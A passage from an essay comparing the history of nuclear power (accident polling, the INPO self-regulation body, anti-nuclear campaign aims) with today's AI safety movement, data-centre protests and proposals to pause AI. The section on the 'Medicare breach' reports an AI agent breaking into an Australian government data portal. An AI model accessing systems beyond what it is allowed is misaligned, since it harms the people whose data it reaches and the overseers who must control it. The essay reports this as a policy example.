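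Campaigners may have caused some of this earlier shift, since they were well organised by the mid-1970s. They gained few supporters from the accident itself. Sympathy for the anti-nuclear movement rose by about 4 points, and only 15 to 20 percent of Americans agreed with its most militant members that every plant should close permanently. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by just 2 points, to 30 percent.

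The wording of a poll question could affect the answers more than the accident did. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent opposed new licences if the government required better safety standards. A campaigner and an industry lobbyist could each have cited a poll to claim that most of the public agreed with them.

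People most consistently wanted stricter regulation, which is the kind of public pressure a regulatory ratchet depends on. Gallup found that the share who wanted nuclear plants to cut back operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It fell to 55 percent in 1980 and was back at 66 percent after Chernobyl.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

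The Chernobyl accident in 1986 had a larger and longer-lasting effect on American opinion. Opposition to a local plant reached 73 percent that June. For the first time, a majority of Americans, 62 percent, opposed building more plants anywhere in the country. Rosa reports that in March 1999 opponents still led by 60 percent to 26 percent.

Utilities placed their last orders for American reactors in 1978, before either accident, which suggests that accidents did not end the building of reactors. Twice as many people supported new plants as opposed them that year, and national opinion turned clearly against new plants only eight years later. Opposition to local plants fits the timing better, because it became the majority view in 1978. Even so, utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years as demand for electricity slowed.

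Chernobyl's effect in Europe varied by country. A 1986 CIA review cites a newspaper poll in which 79 percent of Italians opposed new plants, and a demonstration of nearly 80,000 people. It describes the political effect in France as minimal. According to Franchino, who studied European attitudes to nuclear risk, France connected ten new reactors to the grid between the accident and the end of 1988, and Britain and Germany connected three each. Construction of all these reactors began long before the accident, so the slowdown that Makarin and colleagues measured would have appeared mainly in later years.

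European support for nuclear power then recovered. In autumn 2009, 39 percent of people in the European Union wanted to keep nuclear power's share of their energy the same, and a little under a fifth wanted to increase it, according to *A divided Europe* (Peachey, 2010).

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, pollsters reported that support for nuclear power had collapsed around the world. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* puts support at 38 percent, down from 54 percent. The 54 percent figure is doubtful, however. If 38 percent supported nuclear power, about 62 percent opposed it, and 26 percent of those opponents said Fukushima had caused their opposition. That is about 16 percent of everyone asked, which matches the reported 16-point drop. Ipsos therefore seems to have calculated the earlier level of support from people's memories of their own opinions,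 which are often unreliable.

GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) offers a better comparison, because the firm had asked about new reactors in many of the same countries since 2005. Opposition grew in most of them but hardly changed in Britain or the United States. The biggest effect was in Germany, where 52 percent supported closing every reactor. HuffPost UK's *After Fukushima Public Opinion is Still Unclear on Nuclear Power* (2012) reports that British support had returned to its earlier level within a year, while in Germany and Italy the accident had "galvanised already negative views".

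American support also fell and then recovered. SEJ's *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis* cites a poll in which 39 percent favoured more use of nuclear power, down from 47 percent the previous October. But in Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012), the share who favoured nuclear power as one source of electricity was the same as just before the accident.

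| Accident | What Americans were asked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Build more plants? (supporters' lead) | 26 points | 1 point at first, 12 points by January 1980 |
| Three Mile Island | Against a plant in their area | 56% (October 1978) | 60% (April 1979) |
| Chernobyl | Against a plant in their area | 60% (April 1979) | 73% (June 1986) |
| Fukushima | Favour more use of nuclear power | 47% (October 2010) | 39% (spring 2011) |
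| Fukushima | Favour nuclear power as one source of electricity | 57% (early March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) |

Later changes had little to do with accidents. American support fell to 44 percent by the middle of the decade, a drop Gallup attributes mostly to cheap oil and gas. Gallup (2019) found the country evenly split, with 49 percent on each side. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm specialising in nuclear energy, now reports 77 percent in favour. The two firms may have asked the question differently, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

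### What reactor owners did after 1979

The accident also frightened the companies that owned reactors. By the end of 1980 every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined a new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect members' plants, approve their training programmes and tell other members about faults they find. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million.

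INPO can't revoke a licence. Instead, according to James Ellis, a former head of the institute, it gives each plant a confidential numerical grade, and a bad grade can raise the owner's insurance rates and embarrass its managers in front of their peers. Companies gave the institute this much power over them because they recognised that the actions of any one utility would affect all the others, according to a description of the institute published by the NRC.

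David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, tested whether American reactors became safer. Serious accidents are too rare to use as a measure, so the researchers counted unplanned shutdowns, most of which begin when equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake. A sudden shutdown also puts great stress on the equipment. They used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, and allowed for the time since each plant last refuelled and the length of its previous shutdown, because both affect the chance of another shutdown.

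The average risk of an unplanned shutdown was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in the years before the accident, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. Most of the improvement was at plants that had been unreliable. The risk at the Palisades plant in Michigan fell from more than twice the original average to slightly below it, while most plants with a good or middling record did not change significantly.

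Nobody knows how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also rewrote its rules after the accident, inspected plants more often and, in the late 1980s, kept several closed for years. David and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two organisations, and in their summary they credit efforts led by the NRC. Both organisations had pushed for better training, and utilities increased their number of full-scale control room simulators from 12 to 71 in these years.

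Unplanned shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of danger. By this measure, the plant with the lowest risk of the 47 before the accident was Three Mile Island's other reactor, which stood next to the one that melted and had the same owner. In 1978, someone relying on it would have considered that owner one of the best operators in the country.

The industry's safety record was still flawed thirty years later. In 2011 the NRC sent special inspection teams to plants 15 times after equipment failures and other troubling events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* (2012) attributes many of these events to owners who had tolerated known safety problems.

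Safer plants also produced more electricity. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Public opinion has changed so has nuclear power*, a typical American reactor ran at a little over 60 percent of its capacity before the accident and at about 90 percent in the 2000s. The same plant, with much of its original equipment, was producing roughly 45 percent more electricity. Critics who describe safety purely as an expense leave this out. However, utilities also had commercial reasons to run their reactors harder, and some would have improved without INPO.

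But better operation did not revive orders for new reactors. Most Americans never wanted to close the existing ones, which INPO helped to keep running, but in 1999, after twenty years of improvement, most still did not want more built.

### Trust, and the case for copying the reactor operators

Jim Prosser applied this history to AI in a February 2026 essay that Gruber (2026) quotes at length on his technology blog. Prosser thinks the disasters killed nuclear power, rather than bad communication. But he argues that the industry had spent two decades talking over the public's head, so it had not built up public trust by the time the disasters happened. He quotes the nuclear pioneer Alvin Weinberg, who admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was a question "that we missed rather badly".

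Prosser thinks AI companies are making the same mistake. People worry about their jobs, their children's homework and their privacy. He accuses Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, of answering these worries with talk of a mission for civilisation. He compares this to a doctor who responds to a patient's sore knee with a lecture on the elegance of the skeleton.

Prosser wrongly writes that more than a hundred planned reactors were cancelled after the two accidents. Utilities had cancelled dozens of them before either accident. His claim about trust has more support. After Three Mile Island, surveys consistently found that most Americans believed the plant's owner had hidden the danger from them. Although people everywhere heard the same bad news about Fukushima, opinion of nuclear power recovered quickly in Britain but not in Germany, where it had been unpopular for years.

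Better communication might not have helped. Rosa blames the industry's claims themselves. Companies had told people that reactors were safe, that the electricity would be cheap, and that waste was no great problem, and people later felt misled. The Atomic Energy Commission had also tried to hide bad results from a test of emergency cooling. An industry with this record needed to stop making promises it couldn't keep.

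In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article, Akhil Bhardwaj calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness pushes the others to follow and one disaster could discredit them all. He thinks government regulation remains essential, but he wants the companies to act before it arrives, and he offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint.

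The oil industry once considered the same model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission invited INPO officials to explain how their institute worked. The commission's report, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, found the two industries closely similar in that the reputation of each may depend on its "lowest-performing members". Both also needed the government's permission to operate. But only 26 utilities owned American reactors, at 66 sites, so they could watch each other far more easily than oil companies could. The commission's co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body should supplement strong federal regulation.

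AI has even fewer frontier developers than America had nuclear utilities, which suits Bhardwaj's plan, but two other conditions are missing. Most utilities had local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they had learned, while AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Utilities also knew that the NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice, whereas nobody in the United States has a comparable standing power over an AI model.

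In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. INPO's agreement was also voluntary, but its members let it inspect and grade them, and they had just seen a fellow utility lose a reactor.

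### Did activists and the media magnify the accidents?

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still blame the movement. They can argue that if people panicked over Three Mile Island and Fukushima, where radiation killed almost nobody, the movement must have taught them to.

The film *The China Syndrome* opened twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. Jane Fonda plays a reporter who learns that a power company has covered up a near-meltdown. A Westinghouse executive called the film a "character assassination of an entire industry". Klee calls the real accident a boon for the activists. About 65,000 people attended a rally in Washington that May, and 200,000 attended one in New York in September, where Fonda spoke.

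Some people thought coverage of the accident was overblown. In one national poll, a quarter of Americans said the press had greatly exaggerated the danger. In the Rocky Mountain states, 40 percent called the coverage opinionated and emotional, while 38 percent called it factual.

It is less clear that any of this changed many minds. Most people already opposed a local plant the previous October, so the film can't explain their opposition. Supporters of new plants regained nearly three-quarters of their lead within five months, during the summer between the two large rallies. More plausibly, activists kept attention on the subject and pressed politicians and regulators, who then acted on behalf of a public that was more anxious than hostile.

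The critics' answer also doesn't apply to Chernobyl. That accident killed people and forced a permanent evacuation, so the movement didn't need to exaggerate it. Chernobyl also did more lasting damage to Americans' opinion of nuclear power than Three Mile Island did.

An AI safety advocate could reply that companies should assume the public will overreact to accidents. If a harmless meltdown can lose an industry public support for decades, it is worth spending a lot of money to prevent one. This argument justifies precautions against accidents, such as tests and audits, but not a pause long enough to do as much damage as the public's reaction would.

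### The Medicare breach

AI has not had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, but it has had smaller incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher measures on AI.

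Bhardwaj cites the breach as proof that companies are already losing control of their models. The Australian response fits Klee's forecast that a mishap would lead to regulation. But neither the United States nor the European Union halted AI training because of the breach, so his prediction of decades of delay is still a guess.

The three-month delay resembles the behaviour that lost nuclear companies so much trust. People may forgive a company whose system broke into a government database if little harm resulted, but they are less likely to forgive finding out months later.

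### What Americans think of AI

The public already has a worse opinion of AI than it had of nuclear power before the first famous nuclear accident. Nordhaus (2026) writes in *Could AI Save the Planet?* that most Americans worry that AI will destroy jobs, distrust the information it produces, and doubt that technology leaders will develop it responsibly. More than 70 percent oppose building data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

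In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

The nuclear polls are a reason to read these numbers cautiously. In 1979, opposition could shift by 40 points depending on how strongly the question assured people that reactors would be safe. People who want AI safety rules may not want a pause, and people who oppose data centres may use chatbots every day. Still, if Prosser is right about trust, AI companies would have very little of it if a disaster happened.

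### Opposition to data centres

Protests against data centres are AI's closest equivalent to the protests at reactor sites. In both cases, residents object to a large building that a distant company wants to put near their homes, and they can use local permits and hearings to delay it. A developer that has borrowed money or ordered expensive chips loses money while it waits, as utilities did when reactors were delayed.

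Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025, including $18 billion blocked outright. It counted another $98 billion in the next three months. These totals exaggerate the damage, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may move to the next county. But they suggest that opposition was growing very fast even before the national campaigns of 2026.

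Some places have temporarily stopped approving data centres. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply their drinking water. In early 2026 New York legislators proposed a statewide halt of about three years. These measures are narrower than the federal ban that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want, but a city council can pass a moratorium in weeks.

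Opponents most often complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and many also fear for their jobs. Nordhaus describes student activists from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, storming OpenAI's lobbying offices in Washington that August, saying that AI threatened their job prospects and access to clean drinking water. The National Wildlife Federation calls the AI boom "an environmental justice crisis". Neither group's complaint is about AI escaping human control.

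Some opponents even consider that fear a trick. In *The Superintelligence Racket* (2026), an essay from *In These Times* republished by nuclear-news, Alberto Toscano accuses the industry of warning about catastrophe to win rules that favour the biggest companies. He writes sympathetically about the resistance to data centres but treats talk of existential risk as part of the companies' business plan, which would make him an uncomfortable ally for AI safety advocates.

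Others combine the two causes. Conley (2026), in *‘Hit the Brakes’*, reports that Sanders, whose bill would stop new data centres, also wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence because "the future of humanity is at stake". Bapna, in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, attributes the backlash to frustration with how companies build data centres and growing distrust of what the buildings are for. AI safety advocates have probably added to this distrust by explaining for years why people should be afraid of the technology.

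The website that reposted Toscano's essay, along with Conley's and Steinbock's articles, covers the nuclear industry from an opponent's point of view. Pethokoukis could fairly cite it to support his claim that the same activists oppose both AI and nuclear power. But one website isn't enough to show that, and this one carried two opposite opinions about whether AI might kill everyone.

Judging by the reasons opponents give, AI safety advocates seem to account for only a small part of local opposition to data centres. Most of it would exist without any concern about existential risk, because people also object to warehouses and power lines. If data centres come to be opposed as nuclear reactors were, it will be unfair to give safety advocates most of the blame, though they could still end up campaigning alongside people with quite different aims.

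### The environmental cost of blocking data centres

Nordhaus argues that this opposition may harm the environment it is meant to protect. He considers the complaints about water and electricity prices dubious, and the one about short-term carbon emissions only somewhat more credible. In his view, clean power stations get built when demand for electricity grows fast. The American reactor boom of the 1960s and 1970s followed the rapid growth of the grid after the war, and growing demand in China and India later drove the expansion of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. He thinks demand from data centres could now get clean power stations built in the United States. His account fits the construction records, since American utilities abandoned many reactors once demand slowed.

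But demand brings whatever power is quickest and cheapest to build, and Nordhaus admits that for data centres this is often natural gas and sometimes coal. PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026) reports researchers' estimate that generating electricity for the 400 largest centres produced about 28.3 million tons of carbon dioxide. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, cites a much larger figure for planned centres, which could add up to 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or 45 percent of what the whole American power industry emits. Together, these figures imply that the 400 largest centres account for only about 2 percent of the industry's emissions today. The estimate for planned centres is an upper limit, and companies will never build many of them.

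AI might also reduce emissions elsewhere. Scientific American reports a Grantham Research Institute estimate that AI could cut the world's emissions by up to 5.4 billion tons a year over the next decade, more than its data centres would add. That depends on people using AI to improve transport, energy and food production, and companies could also use it to find more oil.

Blocking a reactor meant losing clean electricity and often burning coal instead, whereas blocking a data centre reduces electricity use unless the company builds it elsewhere. Nordhaus fears that opposition to data centres will raise emissions. That would happen only if data centres led to so much new clean power that it cut other customers' fossil fuel emissions by more than the data centres' own gas plants added. This might be true of a developer that pays for new reactors or solar farms, but not of one that installs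 gas turbines beside the building. Residents who stopped a gas-powered data centre would have a better environmental case than most opponents of nuclear power had.

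## Aims and conduct of the two movements

Critics who call AI safety advocacy the same kind of movement as the campaign against reactors are partly making a claim about what its advocates want. A campaigner who wants safe reactors can stop once reactors are safe, but one who wants people to use less electricity has reason to continue. Both may ask for the same rules for years, so their public demands are a poor guide to what would satisfy them.

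### How the Sierra Club came to oppose reactors

The Sierra Club, a conservation group founded in California in 1892, first opposed a nuclear reactor at Bodega Bay. *Battle for Bodega Bay* (Wellock, 1992) begins with a 1958 letter to the club's conservation chairman from someone who feared the reach of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) and wanted to stay anonymous. The club's board opposed the plant because it would spoil the scenery, and declined to argue that nuclear power was unsafe.

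PG&E bought part of the Nipomo Dunes, which the Sierra Club wanted for a park. William Siri, the club's president and a biophysicist who considered nuclear power safe, negotiated a trade in which the company would spare the dunes and the club would accept a reactor at nearby Diablo Canyon. The board approved the trade in May 1966 by 9 votes to 1, although Siri had never been in the canyon and had only flown over that stretch of coast (Schrepfer, 1992, *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*).

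Opponents of the trade objected to losing a wild piece of coast, and some also feared radiation. In a 1967 referendum, Sierra Club members upheld the trade by 11,341 votes to 5,225. The opponents then won a majority on the board and reversed the policy in December 1968, but the next spring members rejected both the reversal and the opponents' candidates. David Brower, the club's executive director, had sided with the opponents. He resigned and founded Friends of the Earth. As late as 1972, the club's directors voted twice not to oppose nuclear power.

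Two discoveries helped change their minds. Federal hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that the government's assurances about emergency cooling relied on computer models that nobody had tested in a working plant. Then, in November 1973, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that a geological fault ran about two and a half miles from the Diablo Canyon reactors. The designers had thought the nearest major fault was twenty miles away. Experts judged that the closer fault could produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, while the reactors could withstand one of 6.75. Early in 1974 the board voted to oppose new reactors.

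The Sierra Club argued about reactors for eight years and changed its policy after learning something new, which doesn't fit Aaronson's picture of activists free of doubt. Some of the club's supporters of nuclear power were also realistic about the risks. Siri correctly predicted a meltdown somewhere within twenty-five years. He also expected people to say how terrible it was and then switch the television back to the baseball game.

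The wording of the 1974 resolution supports the critics' case more. The board opposed new reactors until governments had dealt not only with accidents, waste and the spread of weapons, but also with "energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth". Engineers might have solved the safety problems, but no improvement to a reactor could have met the condition about growth.

Other groups also moved from demanding safer nuclear plants to demanding an end to them. The Union of Concerned Scientists had begun by criticising emergency cooling. In October 1979 its deputy director told students that the risks of nuclear plants justified stricter regulation "and eventual shut-down", according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCS Efforts in Public Policy Seek* (1979).

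### Did opponents want energy to be expensive?

Some opponents of nuclear power wanted to limit the supply of electricity. David Brower argued in 1966 that more electricity would bring more industry and people to California and destroy its scenery. Martin Litton, a travel editor on the Sierra Club's board, said the state needed no new power plants anywhere.

Michael Shellenberger, who campaigns for nuclear power, argues in Public Utility Fortnightly's *Clean Energy Is on the Decline* that these activists found that their message about growth was unpopular and decided to frighten people instead. He quotes Litton as saying that he didn't worry about nuclear accidents "because there are too many people anyway", and that "playing dirty if you have a noble end" is fine. Another Californian activist, Doris Sloan, spoke of using "the most emotional issue you can find".

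These quotations are damning about Litton, but Shellenberger generalises from a few Californians to a whole movement. Brower, at least, openly argued against growth to the club's board, and Friends of the Earth made that argument central to its programme. His fear of radiation was probably also sincere, since nuclear weapons had alarmed him in the 1950s.

Critics who say that activists raised costs on purpose often cite a 1974 memo by Michael McCloskey, who had succeeded Brower at the Sierra Club. McCloskey writes in the memo that the club's campaign about nuclear hazards "will supply a rationale for increasing regulation" and, after some missing words, "add to the cost of the industry". *The Rise of Atomic* takes its quotation of the memo from a speech by Shellenberger.

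The McCloskey quotation is weak evidence of a plan because it is third-hand and has words missing from the middle. He may have been stating an aim or predicting a side effect, and the missing words might settle which. If he did want to raise costs, he was hiding only his method, because the club had openly opposed new reactors that year. Some leaders may well have welcomed higher costs, but one memo can't show that the whole movement planned them, or that the plan worked. Linda Cohen found that contested hearings raised the cost of a plant by at most about 10 percent.

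Activists also publicised costs they had not caused. In his column *The Chained Reactors/Nuclear Power Woes*, Nader warned investors that Boston Edison was spending $300,000 a day on replacement oil while deficiencies kept its Pilgrim plant idle. At that rate, the company would have spent about $110 million in a year.

Later evidence of hostile intent is plainer. *Anti nuclear movement strategy circa April 1991*, a document reposted on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, summarises a conference at which activists discussed using the next severe accident "to kill nuclear power". By then, American utilities had not ordered a reactor for thirteen years.

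### Hearings and lawsuits

In 1967 Fred Eissler, who had cast the only vote against the Diablo Canyon trade, formed one of the country's first groups to intervene against a reactor. Its lawyers told California's utilities commission that nobody could be sure the containment would survive a meltdown, but the commission approved the plant. Five years later, sixty environmental groups jointly took part in the federal hearings on reactor safety, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The movement was still broad when researchers for the Cato Institute's *Nuclear power decision makers speak* interviewed leaders of national environmental organisations, Ralph Nader's group Critical Mass, and regional groups such as the Clamshell Alliance in New England.

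The movement's most consequential lawsuit, over the Calvert Cliffs plant, forced the Atomic Energy Commission to obey the new law on environmental reviews. According to the official history reproduced in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*, the Commission had planned to accept a certificate that a plant met water quality standards instead of examining the plant's effects itself. The Commission could have avoided the delay by applying the law properly from the start, though a utility waiting for a licence may have seen the lawsuit as obstruction.

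The fault near Diablo Canyon is a similar case. Friends of the Earth complained that oil geologists had mapped ninety miles of it by 1969, and that their findings had appeared in a government study in 1971. PG&E had to modify the reactors and received its licence late. The fault was real whatever Brower thought about economic growth, so an activist's motives are a poor guide to whether a particular safety complaint is justified.

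### What AI safety advocates ask for

Many of the people who first raised the alarm about AI work on the technology or admire it. After Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared, the campaign group PauseAI objected to being called anti-AI and said that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. That is the group's own description, and its members could still turn against the technology, as Brower turned against reactors after being, by his own account, "pro-reactor for twenty-three years."

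PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), two activists who wanted to use it, Sam Kirchner and a man named Reichstadter, founded a separate group, Stop AI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Kirchner later disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader. Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. These groups came under scrutiny in April 2026 after an attack on Sam Altman, which AI safety insiders condemned.

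AI safety advocates' demands vary as much as their tactics. Supporters of *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want international limits on particular uses and behaviours, for example a ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a typical protest demand, that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a treaty to stop the training of more advanced systems. He told Greenberg (2026), in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, that he hoped people would eventually build a superintelligence they could steer.

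Some of the AI safety movement's demands have grown. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a pause of at least six months. By 2025 it was organising a call for a prohibition on superintelligence with no end date. The text appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

The table compares what would have ended each proposed halt.

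| Who asked, and when | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting sponsored by Friends of the Earth, 1971 | All reactors | Proof that reactors are safe, and a way to isolate waste for about 1,000 years |
| California's Proposition 9, 1972 | Nuclear plants in the state | Five years passing |
| Sierra Club, 1974 | New reactors | Policies on safety, waste, weapons, energy use and economic growth |
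| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" |
| Bourgon, 2026 | Training of more advanced AI | A solution to the remaining problems, which he hopes 10 or 20 years would allow |

Most AI safety advocates would apparently accept advanced AI if someone could show that it was safe, whereas Litton thought California needed no more power stations of any kind. But the institute's 2025 statement also requires public support, which engineers can't provide. If most people still disliked AI after scientists were satisfied, the prohibition would continue. Supporters could argue, as Häggström does, that a technology able to transform everyone's life needs public consent. A critic may reasonably object that this condition could keep a ban in place after the original reason for it was gone.

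Some advocates also want more than they ask for. Leahy and Gabe write that too many people in AI safety want progress toward human-level AI to stop but think this is infeasible, and so ask for something milder to be taken seriously. They consider this a mistake. Their account is the closest parallel in AI safety to the McCloskey memo, and it gives some support to Chau's suspicion that modest laws are a first step. But it came from within the movement and, unlike the memo, was made in public.

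### The coalitions of 2026

In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI is already doing. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it was the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. By comparison, an anti-nuclear rally in New York in 1979 drew 200,000 people.

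Much larger organisations were joining at about the same time. In January a meeting in New Orleans produced the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which objects to a race to replace people, first as creators and caregivers and "then in most jobs and decision-making roles". The endorsers named in the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* include Steve Bannon, former national security adviser Susan Rice, several unions and a group of Christian leaders. Ralph Nader and Public Citizen, the consumer group he founded, also endorsed it.

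By the autumn, groups like these were campaigning together. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the partners in a protest planned for 20 October, including groups that worry about dangerous AI, such as Stop the AI Race, as well as Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future takes up the danger but still distrusts the companies that warn of it. In October another group, Guardrails Action, threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026).

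Nader and Public Citizen are better evidence for Pethokoukis's claim about "the same activists" than a website that opposes both technologies. But they are a small part of a coalition that also includes Bannon, who was not a veteran of the reactor protests. The coalition's objections may matter more than whether its members once opposed nuclear power. Proof that AI was safe would satisfy Bourgon, but not a union that opposes replacing its members, because a safe and capable AI might replace even more of them. No safety test could remove that part of the coalition's opposition, just as none could have removed the Sierra Club's objection to growth.

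### The comparison with the nuclear freeze

In December 2026, Rothman compared "the most dogmatic opponents" of AI to the nuclear freeze movement. The comparison fits some campaigners well, since they use the word "freeze" themselves, but it leads to a different accusation from the one about reactors.

The freeze movement began in 1980, when the defence analyst Randall Forsberg wrote a four-page proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Lovely, 59 percent of voters approved it in three Massachusetts districts that also voted for Ronald Reagan, and later referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982 about a million people marched for a freeze in New York. Lovely notes that the movement grew partly out of anti-nuclear campaigning, so some people may well have opposed both reactors and bombs.

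Critics of the nuclear weapons freeze feared that it would leave the United States weaker than the Soviet Union, and their objections had nothing to do with electricity. They asked whether each side could verify the other's compliance and whether the existing arsenals were enough to deter an attack. A critic who makes the same case against an AI freeze has to argue about China and verification.

The nuclear weapons freeze is also too favorable a comparison for AI campaigners. People gave up very little by going without extra warheads, but a freeze on AI might deprive them of new medicines. A joint freeze with China would address the fear of falling behind, but it would extend any loss of benefits to the whole world. Critics have this loss in mind when they compare AI to nuclear power.

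### Ngo's warning from inside the movement

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described a similar danger during the 2023 debate about pausing AI, and disclosed his job as a conflict of interest. He imagined two futures for the AI safety community. In one, it attracts the people who understand advanced models best, and they are ready to write sensible rules when the public demands them. In the other, it comes to resemble the environmental movement, which reaches more people but drives away many of the specialists it needs.

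Ngo worried most about the psychology of the second future. Someone in AI safety had told a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, that people who did such research were "worse than Hitler". Others in AI safety hesitated to pay for ChatGPT, which Ngo compared to environmentalists refusing to fly. He feared that members would see cheerfulness as a sign that someone wasn't serious, and would exaggerate the risks of existing models to win support.

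Ngo expected this to do practical harm. Environmentalists had often blocked technologies that would help with climate change, including nuclear power. AI safety advocates might likewise block research into making AI safe, because that research requires access to advanced models and can make them more capable. He admitted that he had exaggerated both futures. He also said he wanted slower AI development and wasn't asking anyone to stop advocating a pause.

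One person replied that the two stories could be reversed. A community of specialists might make slow progress while drawing talented people into building more powerful AI, and a broad movement might win laws and large sums of money, as environmentalists had for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at funding renewables. But he thought money would do less to speed up AI safety research than it had for renewables, because progress in safety is harder to measure. He was therefore reluctant to trade clear thinking for political success.

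A former climate organiser said his fellow protesters had always told people to listen to scientists, but their opposition to nuclear power embarrassed him. Another commenter disputed Ngo's explanation for the new interest in a pause, arguing that people expected dangerous AI sooner and had less time to wait for research results, not that they had given up on research. The same commenter guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to go wrong, so a similar decline in AI safety might come too late to matter.

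The sharpest disagreement was about evidence. One participant proposed halting all AI experiments until most researchers with at least fifteen years of full-time work on the problem agreed on a safe plan. Very few people had studied it for that long in 2023, so the vote could not have been held for years. Ngo compared the proposal to asking medieval theologians to work out physics without experiments. If he is right, a strict pause could keep people from gathering the evidence needed to end it.

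There are some signs of the culture Ngo feared. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that correcting mistaken claims about data centres does AI safety more harm than good, because it sounds condescending. That may be good advice about manners, but a movement that lets false claims stand because its allies believe them is moving in Sloan's direction.

### Advocates who regret what happened to nuclear power

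Many AI safety advocates respond to the nuclear comparison by agreeing that the movement against nuclear power did harm. Alexander agrees, but argues that nobody should stake all of civilisation on AI. Bourgon told Greenberg that the slowing of nuclear power was "kind of a tragedy", because public fear went far beyond the real risks and people lost enormous benefits.

Bourgon also finds the history of nuclear power encouraging, because if governments could hold back a useful technology by mistake, they can surely hold back a dangerous one on purpose. His other example is the genetic engineering of human embryos. Tens of thousands of people could do this work on their own, but scientists agreed not to, and anyone caught breaking the taboo loses funding and is shunned. He hopes a shared fear of superintelligence would help enforce a treaty, so that it wouldn't require a police state.

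These examples show that restraint is possible. Critics of AI safety already accept that, but object that it can happen even when it does harm. Bourgon answers them by arguing that AI is far more dangerous than a reactor. He puts the chance of losing control of superintelligence "maybe in the high double digits". If AI would otherwise end all death, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 15 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. Someone with Bourgon's estimate could think a cut that large achievable, but Aaronson's estimate of 2 percent is too low to allow it.

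He doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and doubts that it could be. He calls a treaty a stopgap because he expects it to become harder to enforce as researchers learn to train powerful models with less computing power. Wanting only a temporary halt sets him apart from people who oppose a technology as such. However, the design of an AI law matters more than its supporters' opinion of nuclear power, because an advocate who likes reactors can still support a law that goes wrong in the way reactor regulation did.

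### Rules designed to stay narrow

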